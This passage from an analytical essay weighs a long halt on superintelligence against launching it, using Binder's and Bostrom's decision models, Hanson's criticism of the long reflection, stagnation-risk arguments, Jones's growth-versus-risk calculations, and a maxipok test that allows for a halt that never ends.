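Some philosophers have proposed a very long period of deliberate restraint. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards commit to irreversible projects such as settling other star systems. Ord calls the middle stage the "long reflection". According to a passage quoted in Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Ord suggested that it might last for centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested that it might last a million years.

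The proposal depends on option value. A civilization that has made itself safe loses little by waiting, compared with what it would lose by filling the galaxy according to a mistaken idea of what is good. People could still develop some technologies, such as cures for diseases, while they debated. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a stricter version, in which people would not yet build powerful AI. The essay argues that people are too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and too unaware of how bad they are. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. This version is more likely to continue forever, because people who misjudge their own competence cannot easily tell when they have become competent.

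The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices happen to push society in the same direction, and after a few decades their combined effect is impractical to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a government would need to control far more of life than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

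Hanson then argues that the period might never end. People who grew up in it would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so. That group would have a veto over the whole future of civilization, of the same kind that has kept the whaling moratorium in place for decades.

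*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also warns that limits on physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress. The reflection might then last too long and reach worse conclusions, in which case waiting would have no option value.

One answer to Hanson is that the long reflection has to prevent only irreversible changes, which would take much less control. People could still start religions, rebuild cities and alter their customs, even if these changes would be very hard to undo. But because reversibility is a matter of degree, somebody would have to decide which changes were too hard to reverse. A rule that forbids only extinction would permit almost everything else, including the slow drift in values that worries those who want to reflect, while a rule that forbids much more would again be open to Hanson's objection.

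MacAskill acknowledges a version of this difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A society may have to lock in certain institutions, such as protections for free debate, to prevent any one set of values from taking over permanently. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". A constitution does something similar when it stops a majority from abolishing elections. It restricts one decision to keep many others open, and it works without monitoring everything citizens do.

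Others reply that a static society is less strange than Hanson suggests. For most of human history, technology barely changed within a lifetime, and at times it barely changed for tens of thousands of years. This makes a long reflection seem more achievable, but it also supports Hanson's fear that one could last indefinitely, since those periods of stagnation lasted without a police state to enforce them. Unlike prehistoric people, however, people in a long reflection would know what they were missing and spend their time discussing it.

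Some defenders accept that the period might never end and still prefer it to alternatives such as extinction or a future in which competition gradually removes everything people now value. Hanson ranks these outcomes differently. He finds much to value in the fiercely competitive economy described in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which is made up of emulated human minds running on computers. This part of the disagreement is about values, so better forecasts about institutions would not resolve it.

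The proposal's timing also limits what we can learn from it about a halt on AI. Ord places the long reflection after humanity has dealt with its greatest risks, and most people who take AI seriously expect it to arrive long before a reflection lasting centuries could finish. If people build advanced AI first, they could use it to enforce a few narrow limits with much less intrusion than Hanson expects, but they could also use it to make the reflection permanent. In principle, they could instead use it to guarantee that the reflection ends, because an institution that could follow any instruction faithfully for a million years could also follow an instruction to dissolve itself after a thousand.

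## What is lost while a halt lasts?

Even a halt that ends exactly as planned can cause permanent losses. Some other disaster may destroy humanity before the halt ends, and people the technology would have saved may die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom expects that a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

Both losses grow with every year of a halt. Each additional year of waiting usually brings less benefit, because it removes a share of a risk that is already smaller. So there is a best time to end the halt, but it depends heavily on whether the aim is to protect humanity as a whole or the people now alive.

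### The risk of another catastrophe

In Binder's 2021 model, the aim is to maximize the chance that humanity survives the wait and then introduces the technology successfully. If the halt lasts t years, that chance is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

The first part is the chance that no other catastrophe happens during the halt, and the second is the chance that the introduction of the technology then succeeds.

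Suppose the transition risk has fallen to p. Waiting another year lowers it by about rp. The price is a chance h of some other catastrophe, which makes a difference only if the introduction would have succeeded, so the expected loss is h(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as rp is greater than h(1 − p), which means as long as

p > h/(h + r)

If background risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk falls by 5% a year, the threshold for going ahead is about 2%. Starting from a transition risk of 20%, society reaches it after about 46 years. Going ahead at once has an 80% chance of success, compared with about 94% after the wait. The chance of another catastrophe during the wait is about 4.5%.

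Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* suggest that 0.1% is a reasonable figure for h. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI accounting for one in ten. The other dangers on his list, mostly engineered pandemics and other human-made threats, add up to about 9% a century. But these are one philosopher's judgments, and the best wait changes a great deal with h:

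| Yearly background risk (h) | Yearly fall in transition risk (r) | Go ahead when transition risk reaches | Best wait from 20% | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 92 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 4 years | 80% |

With a background risk of 1% a year, the best possible halt is barely better than no halt. If the background risk is 0.1%, a halt that overruns by a few decades lowers the chance of success only slightly. Waiting 100 years instead of 46 still gives a 90% chance of success, and a halt has to last more than 220 years before it is worse than going ahead at once.

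If background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, society should eventually introduce the technology no matter how dangerous it is, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. But if people could reduce background risk quickly enough by other means, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely without the technology, and whether to introduce it would then depend on how much better it would make life.

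Binder also notes that many decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%. With r at 5%, it would accept a transition risk of 17%, more than eight times what is best for humanity. Publishing a new safety method that lowered the risk from 25% to 15% could then backfire, because the government might go ahead immediately even though the risk would have fallen much further if everyone had waited.

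### The deaths of people now alive

Bostrom (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to individuals. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth and the median age of the world's population. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at about 0.07% a year, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

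Suppose that the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Building superintelligence would raise the average life expectancy of people now alive if the risk of it killing everyone were below about 97%. The figure is so high because they would all die fairly soon anyway if it were never built. It also depends on how large the benefit is and how many people receive it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it gave 1,400 years to one person in a hundred and nothing to anyone else, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the break-even risk would be 25%.

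The 97% figure is no argument against a pause, because a pause allows a later and safer launch. To find the best time, Bostrom writes m₀ for yearly mortality before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ for mortality after a successful one (1/1,400). Life expectancy with a launch after t years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest at

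t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, the expression equals 0.62, so an immediate launch is best under the model. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years.

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is more than nine years when the risk falls by 10% a year, but less than one year when it falls by 99% a year, because researchers soon make nearly all the safety gains they can. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in the model, because the deaths during a wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

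### Why the two models disagree

Bostrom's formula implies launching once transition risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost the same as m₀/(m₀ + r), which is Binder's threshold with yearly mortality (m₀) in place of background risk. Replacing a background risk of 0.1% with mortality of 2.5% raises the threshold from about 2% to about 32%.

In the table below, transition risk falls by 5% a year and background risk is 0.1%.

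| Initial risk | Aim | Best wait | Risk at launch | Humanity's chance of success | Life expectancy of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Humanity's survival | 46 years | 2% | 94% | 460 years |
| 20% | Longest lives for people now alive | None | 20% | 80% | 1,120 years |
| 50% | Humanity's survival | 65 years | 2% | 92% | 300 years |
| 50% | Longest lives for people now alive | 9 years | 32% | 67% | 770 years |

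Under Bostrom's assumptions, more than two-thirds of the people alive at the start of a 46-year halt would die before it ended. From humanity's point of view, people born in the meantime would enjoy the technology instead. On a person-affecting view, those later people do not make up for the ones who died. Two people who agree on every probability in the table can therefore still disagree about whether to wait half a century or not at all.

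The model makes the gap too wide by assuming that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. The world has about 170,000 deaths a day in a population of more than eight billion, which is only about 0.8% a year, because most people are too young to be at much risk. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but far fewer of them would die during a short halt than the model implies. With mortality of 0.8%, the threshold falls from 32% to about 13%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is then to wait several years instead of launching immediately.

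### How much the results shift

Most people care less about benefits in the distant future, so Bostrom repeats the comparison with future years of life discounted at 3% a year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, so the risk at which launching now is only as good as never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

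Other assumptions favor launching sooner, such as that life after the launch will be twice as good as life before it. When the improvement is very large, discounting itself becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people do not want to wait for the better life. Even then, only a limited risk is worth taking immediately, because people who expect a wonderful future have a strong reason to make sure they reach it.

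Bostrom also allows for *risk aversion*. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. In one version of his model, each additional year therefore adds a little less to the value of a life, at a rate drawn from studies in health economics.

The table shows the best waits as he adds these assumptions one after another.

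| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9 years | None | 14 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| And life afterwards twice as good | None | 7 years | None | 27 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8 years | 4 years | 32 years |

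Bostrom describes most of the delays as modest, which is fair when safety work makes steady progress. When progress is slow and the initial risk is high, reasonable changes in the assumptions can change the length of the delay by decades. These versions of the model also leave out the rapid safety gains he expects once a finished system is available to study.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. By the same formula, with r at 5%, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a transition risk of up to 66%, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 24%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the opposing idea that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, but thinks it rests on confusing age with the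 poor health that now comes with it.

Better medicine would change the answer more than any of this. If treatments developed without superintelligence cut yearly mortality to a tenth of Bostrom's figure, the best wait with an initial risk of 20% would rise from zero to about 35 years. Several readers objected that Bostrom gives too little attention to such treatments, or to *cryonics*, freezing people after death in the hope that doctors can later revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and almost nobody signs up for cryonics. A halt on AI therefore leads to fewer deaths if it leaves medical research free to continue, including research that uses narrower AI systems.

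### Objections to counting only the living

The strongest objections concern what Bostrom's model leaves out. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes that Bostrom built much of his reputation on the importance of future generations, and now publishes calculations that give them no weight. The paper states that it adopts only one perspective. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others will draw. He also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

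The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly observed, in a comment on Bostrom's forum post, that ordinary people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children and grandchildren favors waiting, while concern for parents and grandparents favors speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. That answer covers only living relatives. Bostrom accepted that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

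Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the person-affecting stance is too weak a starting point to be worth working out in such detail. He argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Another reader answered that people's behavior shows little concern for distant generations, citing a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most participants did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. But in the same survey, most participants did judge it uniquely bad when told to assume that humanity's future would otherwise be extremely good.

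Even a little concern for the future changes the results. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested where safety work makes progress.

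The model also doesn't account for how deaths are distributed. Its risk figure can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people who die. It therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of extinction and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and greatly extend the lives of the rest. A reader who pointed this out thought almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, and that extinction is even worse because nobody is left to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

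He also wrote that he sees the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more complicated view, and would not defend it as the correct one. He compares it to a single party in a parliament and thinks it is useful to find out what that party would vote for. This is a reasonable way to use the model. It shows that the deaths during a halt are a large loss, which many arguments for pausing leave out, but it cannot determine how much that loss should count against the rest of humanity's future.

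Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to support the launch of superintelligence, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Majority support would be a sensible requirement for a step that risks everyone's life. But it would also make a halt the default, and people who might have voted to go ahead would die during it.

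### Does stagnation raise the background risk?

Binder's model treats background risk as constant, but a long halt could change that risk. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares humanity to a climber stuck partway up a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays there. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have had to choose between burning fossil fuels until they ran out and giving up much of their standard of living. If it stopped now, dangerous pathogens and nuclear weapons would remain, and better defenses might never arrive.

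In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner develop this argument mathematically, using the idea of a "time of perils", a period in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. They argue that earlier studies made stagnation look better than it is by assuming it carries no risk. If a dangerous technology already exists, faster growth can lower the total risk in two ways.

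Growth can shorten the dangerous period. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of development with a background risk of 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts 50 years, the risk is about 10%. If growth stops partway through and the stage lasts 500 years, the risk is 63%.

Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more of their consumption for safety, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. Pollution has followed it in some countries that grew rich enough to clean up. Aschenbrenner found the same pattern for existential risk, under moderate assumptions, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and elsewhere summed up the result by writing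 that it is "stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

In the 2025 version, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both safety and prosperity. But several assumptions behind this result may not hold for a halt on a single technology.

In a 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner considered an acceleration that affects every sector equally. A halt on superintelligence, by contrast, could leave work on vaccines, clean energy and pandemic monitoring untouched, and governments could put more money into all of them. Stopping AI would then raise background risk only to the extent that these fields need advanced AI. They may need it a good deal, since AI could help design vaccines, though it could also help design pathogens.

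The main argument also concerns only background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides from January 2025 treat transition risk separately. If each new technology carries its own transition risk, developing the same technologies twice as fast does not reduce the number of transitions, and it leaves less time to make each one safe. According to the 2024 draft, acceleration can still increase total risk if it adds enough danger of its own, or if policy fails badly enough. Many supporters of a halt believe both conditions apply to AI.

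Stagnation may also be the safer choice if today's technology is not very dangerous but later technology is. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* compares this to standing at the foot of a mountain of risk. Suppose that background risk is now 0.01% a year, and that proceeding means 50 years at 0.5% a year, followed by complete safety. Proceeding then carries a total risk of 22%, and stagnation would take 2,500 years to build up as much. But a temporary halt postpones those 50 dangerous years, so it reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make them safer.

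Wealth does not necessarily make countries more careful. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of rivals leads states to build dangerous weapons and technologies however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during decades of rapid growth. If competition is the main source of risk, a treaty could do more for safety than another decade of growth, and growth that intensified the competition would increase the risk.

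In the original model, from Aschenbrenner (2020), *Existential Risk and Growth*, even a short stagnation considerably lowers humanity's long-term chances of survival. But if danger rises fast enough as the economy grows and safety research has diminishing returns, catastrophe in the model is eventually certain at any growth rate. A detailed review, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, concluded that the paper should not change anyone's views very much.

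The stagnation argument is strongest against a centuries-long halt on most technology. For a halt of a few decades on one technology, it is mainly a reason to check whether the background risk, h, is rising. If other technologies pushed h from 0.1% to 1% a year during the halt, Binder's threshold would rise from 2% to 17%, and society should go ahead much sooner.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth?

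Wealth is at stake as well as lives, since advanced AI could make people much richer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth. He imagines an AI that society can switch on for as long as it likes (Houlden, 2024, *‘The AI Dilemma’*). While it runs, consumption grows quickly, but each year carries some risk of extinction.

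Society should switch the AI off once the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Surveys suggest that Americans now value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. If the AI delivers 10% growth at a risk of 1% a year, society should run it until that value reaches ten. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit is five, below the current value of about six, so society should never switch it on.

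How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly the satisfaction people get from extra wealth diminishes. If doubling someone's consumption always adds the same satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, with a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, accepting a risk of about 4%. Under the second assumption, even unlimited wealth has only limited value, so it could not justify a very large risk.

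A higher risk is acceptable if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer in the way extra consumption does. If AI halved yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, and people discounted their future at 1% a year, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third. That would justify a one-off risk of up to 25%, even without any growth. Much of the case for accepting a high transition risk therefore depends on medicine, in both Jones's model and Bostrom's.

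Houlden extends the model to include a pause. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, less is lost during a halt, and in one case the best number of years to run the AI falls from 37 to 15. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by 5% or 10% of its value does more harm than good in most of the cases Houlden tries, because it delays the benefits. But the harm is at most about 0.4% of the value of the future, while the gain in the best case is 3.3%. Houlden later found an error in the code that chooses how long to pause, and correcting it makes pausing worthwhile in some additional cases.

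In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development continues and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of output each year if the spending removed the risk entirely. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

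Jones's full model leads to a higher recommended level of spending, 15.8% of output a year for ten years under its main assumptions. That seems too high by Jones's own figures. It would cost about $134,000 per person, but in the model, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, a reduction worth only $50,000. The simpler calculation is more reliable, and it applies to a halt as well as to safety research. If a halt lowered the risk of death from AI by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $100,000 to each American now alive, minus the value of any income and years of life they lost by waiting.

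## How does maxipok weigh a halt that may never end?

Maxipok considers only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so it doesn't count delay against a halt that makes a technology safer. But it does count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who follows the rule has to compare the danger that a halt removes with the danger that nobody ever lifts it.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

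*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with how much humanity could lose by delaying space settlement. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, each second of delay in settling them would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

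Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put preventing extinction, which would lose the entire future, ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause last "years or decades", so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of the future.

Suppose the future will last T years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the total value. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves about 1% of the total value, so the loss and the gain are equal when d = 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, d is ten million years. Bostrom puts the value of one percentage point at "over 10 million years" of delay because galaxies last longer than a billion years. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in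 100 million.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. He thinks many other people should agree if they believe that much of what is good grows with the number of good lives and do not heavily discount the future.

The calculation assumes that the delay ends. Ten million years is only 1% of a billion-year future, but a permanent halt would forfeit all of it. Bostrom's abstract defines safety as the probability that colonization will "eventually occur", which a permanent halt reduces to zero. Lowering risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of ten million years, but only about a 1% chance that the delay never ends. Let q be the chance that nobody ever lifts the halt. If the halt lowered transition risk from 20% to 19% and nothing else could go wrong, it would be worthwhile only if q were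 below 1.2%.

The calculation also assumes that humanity survives the wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is less than one in 20,000. Background risk would have to be about one in a billion a year for a ten-million-year wait to add only one percentage point of risk. Bostrom's figure therefore shows how little a delay matters compared with losing the future altogether, but not that a halt of ten million years would be wise.

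Barnett also questions whether a civilization that resumes after a very long delay would be as valuable as the one that stopped. A million years of cultural and biological change could alter what people care about. Anyone who thinks human values are so fragile that AI would probably lose them has reason to worry about this too. The concern is much weaker for a halt of a few decades.

Bostrom limited his 2003 conclusion to people who want to maximize total well-being. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, speed matters as well as safety, because people now alive must survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 models develop this person-affecting side of the argument. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he cites his 2003 result as showing that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist. He leaves a new analysis from that perspective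 for future work, so he has not calculated how the chance of a permanent ban changes his 2003 conclusion.

### When does a permanent halt count as a catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. One is human extinction. Another is permanent stagnation, which means never reaching *technological maturity*, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. In the other two, humanity reaches technological maturity but either does so in a badly flawed form or later ruins its prospects.

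Permanent stagnation has three subtypes in the 2013 paper:

- *Unrecovered collapse*: civilization loses much of its technology and never regains it.
- *Recurrent collapse*: civilization collapses and recovers in an endless cycle.
- *Plateauing*: progress levels off far below technological maturity.

A permanent halt on a crucial technology would be a case of plateauing. But many permanent bans would not qualify. If nobody ever built another supersonic airliner, for example, humanity would keep nearly all of its potential. A permanent ban on advanced AI is more likely to qualify, because superintelligence might be necessary for technological maturity. Some critics add that enforcing such a ban forever would require either ending technological progress in general or constant surveillance, and they regard each as an existential catastrophe in itself.

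Under maxipok, whether people can reverse a halt matters only because it affects their chance of eventually reaching an OK outcome. The principle includes no general rule in favor of halting or keeping options open.

### A test for halting

A society that halts reaches an OK outcome only if someone eventually lifts the halt, no other catastrophe happens first, and the technology then arrives safely. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply. A society that goes ahead now needs only the last of them, at today's level of risk. Under maxipok, halting is better when

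(1 − q)(1 − s)(1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

Suppose that transition risk is 20% now (p₀) and would be 5% after a halt (p₁), and that the chance of another catastrophe during the halt (s) is 2%. Going ahead now has an 80% chance of an OK outcome. A halt that was certain to end would have a 93.1% chance (0.98 × 0.95). If q is the chance that nobody lifts the halt, halting gives a better chance of an OK outcome when q is below about 14%.

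Now suppose transition risk is 5% and a halt would lower it to 2%, with s unchanged. Going ahead has a 95% chance of an OK outcome, and a halt certain to end would have a 96% chance. Halting is now better only if q is below about 1.1%.

Both halts remove more than half of the transition risk, but the highest q at which halting is better is about 13 times as high in the first example as in the second. A halt's benefit cannot exceed the risk it removes, so even a perfect halt, with p₁ and s both zero, is a mistake if q is higher than p₀. When the halted technology is fairly safe, there is less risk to remove, but other dangers are just as great and lifting the halt may be just as hard. When all the probabilities are small, halting is better roughly when q is less than p₀ − p₁ − s, which is 13 percentage points in the first example and one in the second.

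| Transition risk now (p₀) | Transition risk after the halt (p₁) | Other catastrophe during the halt (s) | Halting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 36% |
| 20% | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% | Going ahead is better at any q |

When the initial risk is low, the case for halting is therefore sensitive to small errors in the estimates. In the 5% example, an error of one or two percentage points in any of them can change whether halting is better, and past halts don't provide enough evidence to tell whether q is 1% or 3%. If one halt in 20 became permanent, halting would be clearly better in the 20% example, with an 88% chance of an OK outcome against 80% without a halt, but worse in the 5% example, with 91% against 95%.

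Under maxipok, a 1% chance of extinction is not by itself reason enough to stop, though people sometimes argue that it is. If s is 2%, going ahead with a 1% risk is better even if the halt would completely remove that risk and be certain to end.

The test treats the chance that a halt ends as unrelated to how dangerous the technology still is, but the two may be connected. If the halt became permanent only in cases where the technology would have caused a catastrophe, its permanence would not lower the chance of an OK outcome, because going ahead would have failed anyway. In the 20% example with q and p₁ both at 5%, this would raise the chance of an OK outcome from 88% to 93%. The connection can also make the outcome worse. If cautious governments keep the halt and a reckless rival breaks it, the least careful party develops the technology, and p₁ is higher than if the governments had ended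 the halt themselves.

### Replacing q with the length of the halt

With a fixed q, a halt either ends or lasts forever. Alternatively, the halt can have a constant yearly chance c of ending, as in the earlier comparison of stagnation with extinction, where the chance that a catastrophe comes first was h/(c + h).

If h is 0.1%, this chance is about 2% for a halt that would last 20 years on average and 17% for one that would last 200. It takes the place of both q and s, so halting is better when

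c/(c + h) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

In the 20% example, halting is better if the halt would last less than about 190 years on average. In the 5% example, the limit is about 32 years. If h were 0.01%, both limits would be ten times as long. Making the world safer during a halt therefore makes ending the halt less urgent. As background risk approaches zero, maxipok allows almost any delay that eventually ends, which is close to Bostrom's position in 2003.

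A constant c leaves out entrenchment, which makes a halt less likely to end the longer it lasts. One way to include it is to assume that nine in ten halts would last an average of 20 years, and that the tenth would become entrenched and last an average of 2,000. The chance of a catastrophe before the halt ends is then 8.4%, and the entrenched case accounts for about four-fifths of it. Halting is still better in the 20% example, with an 87% chance of an OK outcome compared with 80% without a halt. It is still worse in the 5% example, with a 90% chance compared with 95%.

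The average halt in this mixture lasts 218 years, which is over the 190-year limit even though halting is better. The limits apply only if the yearly chance of the halt ending stays constant. If it doesn't, the chance of getting stuck and how long people would then stay stuck are more informative than the average length.

### Are futures all or nothing?

Every outcome so far has counted as either OK or a catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this division is too simple and that maxipok can therefore give harmful advice. The rule rests on an assumption they call *Dichotomy*, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move it to a point in between. If that were true, the only important way to improve the long-term future would be to make the near-worthless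 outcomes less likely.

Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does nothing useful, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action changes these to P′ and K′. MacAskill and Assadi divide its total effect into two parts:

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The first part, *existential impact*, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, *trajectory impact*, comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs. Someone who follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

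In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future without that government is worth 100 when humanity survives, the existential impact of creating it is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Maxipok favors creating the government, even though doing so lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

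A halt that needs intrusive worldwide enforcement could also permanently reduce the future's value, even if the halt ends. Losing 5% of that value is as bad, in expectation, as a 5% chance of losing all of it, so the limits on q also apply to the share of value lost. In the 20% example, a halt that was certain to end would still be a mistake if enforcing it permanently reduced the future's value by more than 14%. In the 5% example, the limit is 1.1%.

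#### The case for Dichotomy

Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". He suggested that they might, because sufficiently good civilizations may all approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep existing goals. Very rich people might spend most of their wealth on moral aims once they had satisfied their own needs, but those aims could be mistaken, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a favorite god.

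Another defense is that the best use of resources may be at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. If so, a civilization that misses this use has a nearly worthless future compared with one that finds it. As some evidence, MacAskill and Assadi quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. But in their informal polls, people generally refused a coin flip between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about the claim.

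They then give two arguments against Dichotomy that apply even if one of these defenses is right. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group uses half the stars as well as possible and another wastes the rest, the future has about half its possible value. The division could last, because the distances between stars may make each group's territory easy to defend.

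The second argument starts from the fact that nobody knows whether civilizations converge or how much better the best uses of resources are. Averaging a forecast with two sharp peaks and one that is spread out gives some probability to every level between the peaks. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true, those cases will dominate the average and maxipok will still be roughly right. But they object that the same reasoning gives even more weight to still more extreme theories, without limit.

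The argument from division is strongest when there are few groups. One reader pointed out that if thousands of groups with different aims settled space, their successes and failures would average out, and nobody could do much to change the total. Surviving until the division would then matter most, which is close to what maxipok recommends.

#### Is the target too strict?

MacAskill and Assadi state maxipok precisely before rejecting it. They take it to claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is close to the best overall is also nearly as close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

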